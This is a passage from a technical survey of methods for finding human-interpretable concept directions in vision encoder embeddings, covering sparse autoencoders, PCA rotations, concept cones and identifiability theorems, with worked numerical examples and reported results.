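x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector b is a central point of the training embeddings, usually their geometric median, and c sets how strong a signal must be before a coefficient becomes positive. The columns of W_dec are the concept vectors dₖ. The original loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the coefficients:

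L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)

Training must keep each dₖ at length 1, since otherwise it could reduce the penalty by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the coefficients. Even with this constraint, the penalty distorts the coefficients. For a single vector whose correct coefficient is a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the fitted coefficient is too low by λ/2.

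A TopK SAE avoids this by limiting the number of active vectors directly. With s as the limit, the encoder becomes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

where TopK keeps the s largest entries and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just ‖x − x̂‖², usually with an extra term that revives vectors that never become active. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch of images, so a crowded scene can use more vectors than a plain one.

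A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, trains small dictionaries inside a large one. It arranges the vectors in a fixed order, chooses several sizes K₁ < K₂ < … < K, and adds up the reconstruction errors for all of them:

L = Σⱼ ‖x − b − (z₁d₁ + … + z_Kⱼ d_Kⱼ)‖²

If the nested dictionary sizes are 20, 200 and 4,000, the first 20 vectors have to rebuild the embedding as well as they can alone, which favours general concepts, and the later ones add detail. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek designed a version for CLIP that nests the number of active coefficients instead of the dictionary size. Archetypal SAEs keep the vectors close to averages of real embeddings, mainly so that repeated training gives similar results.

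### Completeness as a test of a small set

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early criterion for whether a set contains enough vectors. They compute the dot products of an image's patch embeddings with each concept vector, setting low values to zero. A small network g turns these scores back into embeddings, and the rest of the original classifier, unchanged, makes a prediction from them. The completeness score is

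η = (accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original classifier − chance)

using the best g that training can find. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, chance is 10% and the concept scores give 70%, then η is 0.75.

The completeness score applies to the whole set of vectors. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, m concepts are each present or absent with equal probability, and the classifier outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1, but any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0, because the output still depends on the missing concept, which is equally likely to be present or absent. Scoring the vectors one at a time would therefore not show that the full set is complete. To find a complete set, Yeh and colleagues train the vectors and g together for accuracy, with an extra term that moves each vector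 towards its nearest patches and away from the other vectors.

Completeness cannot show what the vectors represent. Kůr and colleagues measure it as an error in the model's outputs, and prove that this error is at most the reconstruction error times L, the most the classifier can magnify a change in the embedding. Any set that rebuilds the embeddings exactly is therefore complete. The PCA vectors for stripes and water are complete for every possible classifier, although each mixes the two concepts. The criterion is more informative for a small set with a large residual, because it indicates whether the residual contains anything the classifier uses. A frozen encoder may serve many classifiers, and a set that is complete for one may be incomplete for another.

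### Rotating PCA's axes until the coefficients are sparse

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the reconstruction that PCA provides and change only its axes. Their method has four steps:

1. Rescale the rows and columns of the embedding matrix to limit the influence of outliers.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition (SVD), the factorisation behind PCA, and keep the k strongest directions. This gives X ≈ USVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions and US holds the coefficients.
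3. Find the rotation R that maximises the Varimax criterion, which is the variance of the squared coefficients of each concept across images, added up over concepts.
4. Use the columns of VR as concept vectors and USR as coefficients.

The rotation cancels in the product, (USR)(VR)ᵀ = USVᵀ, so the rebuilt embeddings stay the same, but it changes how the coefficients are distributed across the axes. An image with coefficients (1, 1) on two axes can have (√2, 0) after a 45-degree rotation. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 2 before the rotation and 4 after it. Varimax depends on these fourth powers, so it favours axes on which each image has a few large coefficients and many near zero.

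Varimax returns a rotation even for pure noise, where every rotation is equally good. Zhao and colleagues therefore test whether the embeddings have any preferred directions. They take the rows of U, one per image, and measure how sparse the best rotation makes them. They then rotate each row independently at random, which keeps its length but destroys any shared directions, and repeat the measurement many times. The p-value is the share of randomised versions that score at least as high as the original. CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs scored far outside the randomised range. Embeddings of white-noise images did not. Their p-value was 0.81, and 0.62 for a second statistic that measures departure from a Gaussian distribution.

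The test rules out only that the embeddings have no structure, which is already unlikely for a trained encoder. A preferred direction could just as well be a mixture of sky and clouds, or an effect of image compression, as a single concept. The test also applies to the embeddings as a whole, not to each of the k vectors.

The rotated vectors look more coherent in the examples. The strongest images for one rotated vector all showed butterflies feeding, while those for its unrotated counterpart mixed animals with furniture. Zhao and colleagues picked that vector by hand, but a second one, drawn at random from 50, improved similarly.

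They also used the 50 vectors to remove background information from CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. CLIP classified 38.1% of images correctly in the worst combination of bird and background. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 vectors gave 39.0%, and leaving out the vectors most related to backgrounds gave 60.7%. Some of the vectors evidently encode a lot about the background and little about the bird. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because they did not compare this result with removing unrotated vectors.

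These vectors are all perpendicular to each other, so no rotation could recover the stripes and water vectors from the example, which are 53 degrees apart. *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, by Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), tests how much this restriction matters in practice. Their method, CEDAR, learns a rotation of all 768 dimensions of a CLIP embedding. During training it rotates each embedding, keeps only the few largest coordinates, rotates back and measures the error. The researchers compared the 768 resulting axes with SAEs that had 6,144 vectors. With 35% of the variance left unexplained, CEDAR needed an average of 2.7 active coordinates per image, compared with 2.8 vectors for a TopK SAE and 1.6 for BatchTopK. With 25% unexplained, it needed 11.5, compared with 7.0 and 4.2. A large dictionary thus had little advantage over a rotation for rough descriptions, but a larger one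 for accurate descriptions. CEDAR's coordinates can also be negative, and it isn't obvious what a negative value on an axis named "dog" means.

### Several vectors for one concept

A single vector can express how much "animal" an image contains, but not which animal. In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) give each concept a group of vectors. The concept's part of an embedding is a sum of these vectors with non-negative coefficients. All such sums form a cone, and images of a dog and a bird can have components in different parts of the "animal" cone.

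The main version uses labels only to decide which groups an image may use. Its algorithm alternates between two updates. The first finds the best non-negative coefficients for each image, with zeros for every concept the image lacks. The second updates one vector at a time. It takes the images that use the vector, subtracts the other vectors' contributions, and replaces the vector with the direction that best fits the remainder. An autoencoder version instead uses a linear encoder, a ReLU and a linear decoder. To avoid human labels, Li and colleagues either use CLIP to predict which named concepts are present, or leave the groups unnamed and keep only those with the largest coefficients for each image.

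They tested the cones by image retrieval. Given a photograph of a dog and the concept "animal", the system ranks other photographs by their similarity to the animal part of the query alone. Training used only general labels such as "animal", so finding other dogs requires detail that no label supplied. The scores below are the mean average precision of the first 20 results, for CLIP embeddings of MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

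| What the system compares | Same general concept | Same finer category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query embedding | 0.794 | 0.694 |
| Concept part, human labels | 0.975 | 0.810 |
| Concept part, labels guessed by CLIP | 0.891 | 0.689 |
| Concept part, human labels, negative coefficients allowed | 0.936 | 0.664 |

Non-negativity was essential for the finer categories. Labels guessed by CLIP helped with general concepts but not with distinguishing dogs from other animals. Li and colleagues give only examples for the version with unnamed groups, so there is little evidence that cones work without any labels.

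With too few vectors per concept, different animals collapse into the same region, and with too many, the vectors become redundant. The researchers used retrieval performance to choose between 5 and 20.

However, a less selective vector can score higher in retrieval. The animal part can come from fitting the animal cone alone, or from fitting all the query's concepts together, which assigns shared content more carefully. In the dictionary version, fitting the cone alone gave better results for finer categories on MS COCO (0.785 against 0.739). Li and colleagues suggest that content not specific to animals helps to find similar pictures.

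### Learning reading and writing directions in pairs

Reconstruction mainly constrains writing directions. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) drop the reconstruction error and begin with reading directions. They train the following parts together on the patch embeddings of an image classifier:

1. Each concept i has a detector with a reading direction wᵢ and a threshold. Training favours detectors that give clear yes-or-no answers and assign each patch to only a few concepts. It penalises detectors that accept almost no patches or far too many.
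2. The writing direction is sᵢ = cov(x, zᵢ) / var(zᵢ), where zᵢ = wᵢ·x. This is the formula behind the Pattern-CAV, with the detector's own reading in place of a human label. The calculation uses only patches that the detector accepts. Cars and trees rarely share a patch, so over all patches the direction for "car" would include a negative amount of "tree".
3. A penalty keeps wᵢ perpendicular to sⱼ for every other concept j, so that each detector ignores the other concepts. In the stripes example, w₁·d₂ = 0 is the same condition.
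4. The method moves every patch to a point where all detectors are undecided, and favours directions for which the classifier then becomes undecided too. The idea is that a classifier which relies on these concepts should have no preference when all of them are ambiguous.

The last step needs a classifier, so an encoder without one can use only the first three.

On artificial embeddings with three known concepts, the learned writing directions matched the true ones. Removing the penalty in step 3 raised the coefficient error from 0.06 to 0.31. For real networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images to increase a detector's reading and recorded how the embedding moved. About 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement, so detectors were usually paired with the right writing direction.

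The researchers also compared 448 paired directions with PCA and NMF on a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. They gave each vector the label of the annotated concept whose image regions it matched best:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Different labels found | Influence on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 194 | 0.69 |
| Paired directions | 0.82 | 0.21 | 223 | 0.61 |

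Precision is the share of accepted patches that have the label, and recall is the share of patches with the label that the detector accepts. Influence is the average sensitivity of the class probabilities to movement along the vector. The paired directions had the highest precision, while PCA's vectors, which matched annotations worst, had the most influence. A direction that mixes many concepts can easily affect many classes, so high influence doesn't show that a vector represents one concept. Recall was low for all three methods, and even the most precise vectors typically detected only about a fifth of the patches with their label.

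### Concept cones with and without supervision

Rocchi and colleagues argue that supervised and unsupervised methods both learn a cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of some vectors. An SAE combines its vectors with non-negative coefficients, and a concept bottleneck has a vector for each concept and produces non-negative scores. On this view, the methods differ only in how they select the cone. Supervised methods use labels to select one that contains human concepts, while unsupervised methods use reconstruction error and sparsity to select one that describes the embeddings well. PCA does not quite fit this account, because its coefficients can be negative.

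This view suggests a test. If an SAE has found the human concepts among others, then a few of its vectors should combine into each supervised vector v. Rocchi and colleagues look for non-negative weights α that minimise

‖v − (α₁d₁ + … + α_Kd_K)‖² + λ(α₁ + … + α_K)

Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt vectors divided by that of the supervised ones. Three further scores compare the two sets in other ways. R² measures how well a linear map predicts the supervised concept scores from the SAE's coefficients. F1 measures whether the most active SAE vectors correspond to the most active supervised concepts on the same image. Alignment averages the best correlations of each SAE vector with a supervised one, both in direction and in activity. As a control, the researchers ran the same test on SAEs with random weights. These are the results for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 embeddings:

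| Images and SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, trained | 0.139 | 0.860 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| CUB, random | 0.737 | 0.771 | 0.090 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet, trained | 0.010 | 0.767 | 0.151 | 0.353 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.868 | 0.267 | 0.048 | 0.164 |

The trained SAEs failed on coverage, the measure that follows most directly from the argument. On ImageNet they rebuilt 1% of the supervised vectors' squared length, compared with 87% for random vectors. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random vectors spread out in all directions and so form a very wide cone, and they advise against using coverage alone. The same caution applies to their comparison of SAE types. On CUB, the original ReLU SAE reached a coverage of 0.750, far above the TopK version's 0.141 but about the same as the random baseline's.

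Another weakness of coverage is that it compares two kinds of direction. The supervised vectors are reading directions, which multiply the embedding to give a score, while the SAE's dictionary consists of writing directions. In the example of stripes and water, an SAE that found exactly d₁ and d₂ would still fail to rebuild the reading direction w₁ = (1, −0.75), because no non-negative combination of d₁ and d₂ has a negative second entry. The nearest such combination is (1, 0), which has 64% of the squared length of w₁. The figure for w₂ is also 64%, so a perfect dictionary would have a coverage of only 0.64. Comparing the supervised vectors with the SAE's encoder weights, or converting them to writing directions first, would be a fairer test.

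R² avoids this problem because it compares coefficients. On ImageNet, the trained SAE's coefficients predicted the supervised scores much better than the random SAE's did. On CUB the difference was small, presumably because even random projections retain most of the information needed. F1 was low throughout, so the human concepts can be recovered from many SAE coefficients together but seldom correspond to single vectors.

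### Splitting, absorption and merging

A dictionary can contain the information about a human concept and still have no vector for it. This can happen in three ways.

Splitting occurs when several vectors share one concept. A dictionary might have vectors for songbirds, ducks and birds in flight, but none that is active for every bird. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' largest set for ResNet18, 407 vectors matched an annotated concept but had only 269 different labels, so at least 138 vectors shared a label with another. Some of these may represent finer concepts that the annotations didn't include.

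In absorption, a general vector does not activate where a more specialised one does. A "bird" vector might activate for all birds except penguins, which have their own vector. Chanin, Bloom and colleagues named absorption in work on language models, where a vector for words beginning with S could fail to activate for "short".

Sparsity encourages absorption. Let b stand for "bird" and p for whatever distinguishes a penguin from other birds, where b and p are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The embedding of a penguin is b + p. A dictionary with vectors b and p needs two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. A dictionary with b and the combined vector (b + p)/√2 needs only one coefficient, √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the embedding exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty and uses one vector instead of two, so training favours it. The "bird" vector then has a coefficient of zero for penguins.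 A Matryoshka SAE counteracts this if "bird" is among its first vectors and "penguin" is not, because the smaller dictionary made of those first vectors must then reconstruct penguin embeddings without the "penguin" vector.

Merging, or entanglement, occurs when one vector covers several concepts, such as sky and clouds. It is the hardest of the three to repair afterwards. A person who recognises split vectors can add their contributions together, and can add the penguin vector back to the birds. But a single coefficient for sky and clouds is not enough to work out how much belongs to each.

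### Twenty vectors or four thousand

The size of a dictionary affects which of these errors is likely. With only 20 vectors, fitting favors those that most reduce the reconstruction error, and separating two concepts that usually occur together reduces it very little. Suppose sky and clouds have perpendicular vectors of length 1, both appear in 30% of images, and only one of them appears in another 2%. A single vector halfway between them exactly reconstructs images with both and leaves a squared error of 0.5 in images with only one. Separating them would therefore reduce the average error by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If stripes appear in 3% of images, adding a vector for them, also of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, would reduce the average error by 0.03. With room for only one more vector, fitting would add stripes and leave sky and clouds merged.

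With 4,000 vectors there is room for both. Once the common concepts have vectors, however, further ones mostly describe variants and combinations, which is where splitting and absorption begin. The typical outcomes would be:

| Concept | 20 vectors | 4,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and clouds | One vector for both | Separate vectors, if enough images show one alone |
| Birds | Merged with other animals | Split by species, pose or background |
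| Penguins | Part of a general animal vector | Their own vector, with "bird" possibly silent |
| Stripes, if rare | Left in the residual | Perhaps split into zebras, shirts and fish |

These tendencies follow from the loss, and the details depend on the images and the sparsity limit. If two concepts always occur together, no size will separate them, because the embeddings contain nothing that could distinguish them.

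Experiments by Rocchi and colleagues partly support this. As they enlarged their TopK dictionaries, R² and coverage rose, while individual vectors became less similar to supervised ones. They found the best compromise at about twice as many vectors as embedding dimensions, or roughly 1,500 vectors for DINOv2.

A small set also has an advantage that reconstruction scores don't measure. Twenty vectors in 768 dimensions can all have exact reading directions, which is impossible for 4,000 vectors.

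## Mathematical conditions for recovering concepts as directions

A fitting method is identifiable if the data and the fitting rule allow only one answer, apart from the order and scale of the vectors. A person can still recognise a vector for stripes if it is listed third or is twice as long, but may not if it mixes stripes with water. Several theorems give conditions that rule out such mixing. Most of them assume that the encoder, or some hidden representation behind the images, combines concepts linearly, so their relevance depends on how closely real encoders fit that assumption.

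### Two Gaussian concepts

Reconstruction error cannot rule out mixing, and neither can the distribution of the coefficients when there are two independent Gaussian concepts.

Let z₁ and z₂ be the amounts of stripes and water, measured from their averages, and suppose they are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from zero. A scatter plot of the two amounts is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

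u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. With the writing directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the vectors that go with u₁ and u₂ are

(d₁ + d₂)/√2 ≈ (1.13, 0.57) and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 ≈ (0.28, −0.57)

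Either pair of vectors produces embeddings with variances 1.36 and 0.64 and covariance 0.48. These values fully determine a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so more photographs cannot help distinguish the two pairs. The second pair consists of the two mixtures that PCA returned for this example.

Most other distributions do not have this ambiguity. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the points fill a square. After the rotation, they fill a diamond. When u₁ is close to its maximum of √2, u₂ must be close to zero, but when u₁ is zero, u₂ can be anywhere between −√2 and √2. The rotated coefficients are uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a method that tests for independence can rule them out.

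### Independent concepts

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, applied this reasoning to frozen encoders. They suppose that K concepts with amounts z generate each image, and that its embedding is e = Dz, where the columns of the invertible K × K matrix D are the writing directions. A method returns a matrix M whose rows are reading directions. It has recovered the concepts if

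Me = PSz

where P only changes the order and S only changes the scale, possibly including the sign. Two classical results then carry over:

- PCA recovers the concepts if their amounts are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, and the writing directions are perpendicular and of length 1.
- ICA recovers them if their amounts are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The writing directions can have any angles, as long as D is invertible.

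PCA needs unequal variances because it uses only variances and covariances. If two uncorrelated concepts lie along perpendicular directions with equal variance, rotating those directions within their plane changes neither quantity, so PCA cannot identify the original pair. ICA can tolerate one Gaussian concept because its ambiguity arises only when there are at least two, which can be rotated into each other.

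Leemann and colleagues tested both methods on a small network that sorted rendered shapes into eight classes. They used a score between 0 and 1 that measures whether each fitted direction predicts exactly one concept and each concept has exactly one direction. ICA scored 0.65 when the concepts were independent, but 0.31 when the floor and background colours were strongly correlated. The researchers attribute scores below 1 in general to concepts that the encoder represents nonlinearly.

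### Using the encoder's response to pixels

For dependent or Gaussian concepts, Leemann and colleagues also compute how the encoder's output changes with each pixel, information that the embeddings alone do not contain. Suppose that changing a fish's stripes affects only the pixels on the fish, and changing the water affects only the pixels around it. A reading direction for stripes then responds only to pixels on the fish, while one for a mixture of stripes and water responds to both regions. Their method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), therefore searches for reading directions that respond to non-overlapping sets of pixels.

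The theorem requires a "faithful" encoder, meaning that its embeddings are linear in the concepts and that it ignores any small pixel change that no change in the concepts could produce. Non-overlapping responses on a single image are then enough to determine the directions, whatever the distribution of the concepts. For example, the directions for sky and clouds would be separable even if the two concepts were strongly correlated, provided they affected different pixels.

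A second version, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows the affected regions to overlap if the patterns of change, written as lists of pixel values, are perpendicular. Allowing overlap brings back a form of the rotation problem. If one concept brightens the left half of the sky and another brightens the right half by the same amount, then "both halves brighter" and "left brighter, right darker" are also perpendicular patterns. IMA can rule out such mixtures only if the relative strengths of the concepts' effects differ between at least two images.

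In the shape classifier with correlated colours, DMA scored 0.39, compared with 0.37 for PCA and 0.31 for ICA. Without the correlation, DMA scored 0.37, far below ICA. In autoencoders trained on images with one correlated pair of concepts, DMA gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, with scores between 0.51 and 0.75. The researchers also fitted 30 directions to a network trained on CUB's bird photographs, and one ran from black birds to white birds. They could not compute the same score for this network because the full set of concepts that generated the photographs is unknown.

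### Filtered collections

Another way to separate concepts is to compare collections that differ in a known way. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, assume that each image comes from a hidden representation z through an unknown nonlinear function that gives different images for different z. A concept is a vector a whose dot product with z is the amount of that concept. Someone starts with a base collection and makes a new one by keeping images in which this amount is close to some value b. If the person's estimate of the amount has a Gaussian error with variance σ², filtering multiplies the density at z by a factor proportional to

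exp(−(b − a·z)² / 2σ²)

For a filter on stripes, this factor depends only on stripes. Striped animals may also tend to appear in bright photographs, but that correlation is part of the base density, which cancels in the ratio of the two collections' densities. A classifier that learns this ratio therefore learns a function of stripes. The correlation still affects the difference of class means, and in the earlier example it tilted that difference by 18 degrees.

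For n concepts, the theorem requires the base collection and at least n + 1 filtered collections. The concept vectors must be linearly independent, and for every ordered pair of concepts, at least one collection must be filtered on the first but not the second. The values of b must also vary enough, which random values almost always do. The concepts can have any joint distribution in the base collection. Rajendran and colleagues point out that recovering the entire hidden representation usually takes about as many collections as the representation has dimensions, perhaps 1,000, whereas recovering five chosen concepts takes seven.

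The theorem recovers the amount of each concept up to order, scale and a constant shift. It recovers the concept vectors only up to an invertible linear map of the hidden space, because z is unobserved. For any invertible matrix T, Ta and (T⁻¹)ᵀz have the same dot product as a and z. With a frozen encoder, the embeddings are observed, so this ambiguity disappears if the concepts are linear in them, and the result is a set of reading directions. Finding writing directions would still require knowing what else varies with each concept.

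Rajendran and colleagues tested recovering concepts on artificial data with two to four concepts and at most eight hidden dimensions. The average correlation between the true and recovered amounts of the concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

Ordinary class labels can also provide contrast. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that comparing two classes can separate the concepts unique to each class from those of the other class. For example, if sharks have "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean", the comparison separates "shell" from the shark's concepts. With enough variety across classes, it can separate every concept that depends on the class. The theorem assumes that concepts are independent within a class. It applies to a learned nonlinear model of how concepts generate images and excludes purely linear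 relationships, partly because of the Gaussian ambiguity, so it does not guarantee that any method will find directions in a frozen encoder.

### Sparse differences between pairs

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) fits vectors to the differences between paired embeddings. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels whatever the two samples share and leaves only the concepts that changed. The autoencoder reconstructs each difference from as few concepts as possible.

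A limit on the average number of changes rules out the 45-degree rotation in the Gaussian example, even though z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian, if some pairs differ only in stripes and others only in water. For a pair that differs by one unit of stripes, the correct coefficients are (1, 0). After the rotation they are (0.71, 0.71), so the rotated vectors need two nonzero coefficients where the correct ones need one. The same is true of pairs that differ only in water.

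The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The embedding is linear in the concepts.
2. The writing directions of the concepts that change in some pair are linearly independent. There can be no more of these than embedding dimensions, but any number of other concepts may stay fixed within every pair.
3. The changes are varied enough to span all the changing concepts.
4. For each changing concept, there are pairs that leave it fixed, and together these pairs change all the others. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

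Under the first three assumptions, reconstructing the differences recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map. Adding the fourth assumption and the right sparsity limit leaves only their order and scale undetermined. The pairs need no labels, and several concepts may change at once. With three concepts, for example, every pair could differ in two of them.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method only on language models. They measured the average correlation between each concept and its matching coefficient. On simple texts with two correlated concepts, the average was 0.90 for the method and 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs. On longer, more natural texts the advantage was often small. On questions about truthfulness, for example, the method scored 0.76 and the best SAE scored 0.74. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many coefficients as there are changing concepts,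 but in the experiments it had as many as the embedding had dimensions, because nobody knows the number of concepts in real text.

### What a photo collection can provide

Judging from these assumptions, a collection of ordinary photographs could meet some conditions but not others:

| Source of information | Conditions that seem realistic | Conditions that seem doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Non-Gaussian amounts, because most concepts are absent from most photographs | Independence itself, as with sky and clouds |
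| Response to pixels | Separate regions for different objects and body parts | Separate regions for colour, material and lighting |
| Filtered collections | A few dozen collections chosen by label or search term | Filters that select for one concept and nothing else |
| Sparse differences | Few changes between edited versions of a photograph or neighbouring video frames | Few changes between two photographs chosen at random |

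Filtered collections are probably the easiest to obtain. Twenty concepts would need 22 collections, which anyone with a labelled dataset could feasibly assemble. The main risk is that people notice stripes more easily in bright, sharp photographs. Filtering for stripes would then also select for brightness, and the ratio between the collections would no longer depend on stripes alone.

Random pairs of photographs fail the condition for sparse differences because almost none of them keep brightness exactly fixed while other concepts change. A researcher could edit one property at a time, but would then already know which concept had changed and could average the differences directly. The method is more useful for video, where few things change between frames but nobody has listed them. The condition can fail there too, for example if the camera always moves when an animal does.

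The theorems on ICA and pixel responses assume that the concepts account for the whole embedding, but a set as small as twenty vectors leaves much of a 768-dimensional embedding in the residual.

### Why matching names afterwards cannot undo a mixture

Researchers often fit vectors without labels and then name each one by comparing its coefficients with annotations. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one assignment of vectors to concepts with the best total agreement. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that this method recovers the correct assignment exactly when each learned concept is an invertible function of a single true one. Otherwise, interpreting the learned concepts can be arbitrarily difficult.

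A model that predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd can be right every time even if it reduces each digit to "even" or "odd". No renaming can then distinguish a 3 from a 5. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, contrast this kind of collapse with a model that recognises every digit but shuffles the names, for example by always calling a 4 an 8. Matching can repair the shuffled names because the model still distinguishes every digit. They consider it unlikely that a model trained without concept labels will meet the condition by chance.

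Both papers study models trained on task labels, but the same limit applies to vectors fitted to a frozen encoder. In the Gaussian example, u₁ and u₂ each have an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both stripes and water, so the two possible ways to match vectors to concepts score equally well. Under either one, half the variance of the coefficient named "striped" comes from water, even though an average correlation of 0.71 may look like a moderate success.

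Annotations can help recover z₁ here as well as supply names, because (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals z₁ exactly. But finding that combination requires using labels to fit a new vector, and the original vector is still a mixture.

### Perpendicular directions and new combinations

Most of the identifiability theorems assume linear structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a reason encoders might have it. The paper considers classifiers that learn from some combinations of concepts and must recognise the same concepts in unseen combinations.

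Suppose a plain animal on land has the embedding (0, 0), stripes add d₁ = (1, 0), and water adds d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A classifier for stripes learns from three combinations: plain on land at (0, 0), striped on land at (1, 0), and striped in water at (1.6, 0.8). Gradient descent with the usual logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the line where the first entry equals 0.5. The missing combination, a plain animal in water, is at (0.6, 0.8), so the classifier wrongly labels it as striped. If d₂ were (0, 1), perpendicular to d₁, the plain animal in water would be at (0, 1) and the classifier would label it correctly.

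The theorem generalises this to k concepts with two values each. Linear classifiers must be correct on all 2ᵏ combinations and give the same probabilities whichever valid training set they learned from. A valid set can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or one starting combination and k others that each change a single concept. If these requirements hold, every embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each concept's value, and the difference vectors of different concepts, such as striped minus plain and water minus land, are perpendicular. Conversely, embeddings with this structure meet the requirements.

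Real encoders may not be this reliable, and the less reliable an encoder is, the less the theorem supports a penalty that pushes concept vectors towards right angles. Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers can recognise every combination of k concepts only if the embedding has at least k dimensions. Linear classifiers therefore cannot recognise every combination of 32,000 concepts in a 768-dimensional embedding, although a sparse dictionary of 32,000 concepts can still describe images that contain only a few concepts each.

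To see how close existing encoders come, the researchers measured CLIP, SigLIP (another image–text encoder) and DINO models on three collections of images with systematically varied properties, such as shape, size and position. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the centred embeddings of all images with that value. Sums of these vectors accounted for about 40% to 60% of the variation in the part of the embedding that linear probes for the concepts use, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. They rescaled this part before the calculation so that a few strong directions would not dominate.

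Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, compared with about 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts. In an encoder with random weights, the similarity across concepts averaged 0.32, so training seems to bring the directions of different concepts closer to right angles. The similarity within concepts is weaker evidence that each concept has a constant direction, because a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and the random encoder also had higher similarity within concepts than across them.

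Encoders whose embeddings were closer to a sum of concept vectors also recognised more of the unseen combinations. This agrees with the theorem, but stronger encoders may do better on both measures for other reasons.

### Separable concepts without a common direction

A linear probe can be highly accurate even when a concept has no constant direction. Suppose changing a handwritten two into a three moves the embedding from (0, 0) to (1, 2), while raising a third finger in a picture of a hand moves it from (0, 5) to (1, 3). A probe that separates twos from threes by checking whether the first entry exceeds 0.5 is right in all four cases. Yet the two changes, (1, 2) and (1, −2), have a cosine similarity of −0.6, and the difference of class means across all four pictures is (1, 0), which matches neither change.

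Sonthalia and colleagues tested for constant directions directly in 46 vision encoders. Photographs that differ in only one concept are rare, so they constructed approximate pairs. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits, they matched each two with a different three so that the total distance between the paired embeddings was as small as possible. They then compared each pair's difference with the average difference of the other pairs. To test whether the direction carried over, they compared it with differences from another kind of picture, such as raised fingers. The table shows how often the agreement was significantly better than for random pairs:

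| Change | Same kind of picture | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Directions carried over best when the visual evidence for a concept stayed similar. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, whereas a wet road and a wet dog may share few visual features. The type of encoder also mattered. For the change from two to three, a CLIP model had a detectable common direction in all 12 comparisons between kinds of picture, while a vision transformer trained on class labels had none in 8 of them.

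A detectable direction can still be weak. In that CLIP model, the average cosine was between 0.51 and 0.74 within one kind of picture, but only between 0.08 and 0.29 across kinds. The matching is also imperfect, because pictures with nearby embeddings may still differ in other concepts. The theorems on ICA and pixel responses can apply to a direction that holds for only one kind of picture, since Leemann and colleagues require linearity only in the region of the embedding space where one applies the method.

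### Concepts as curved surfaces

A concept may also lack a single direction within one kind of picture. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so a circle fits it better than a line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose that an embedding is a sum of points on several low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds, one for each concept present. A single direction is the special case in which the surface is a straight ray.

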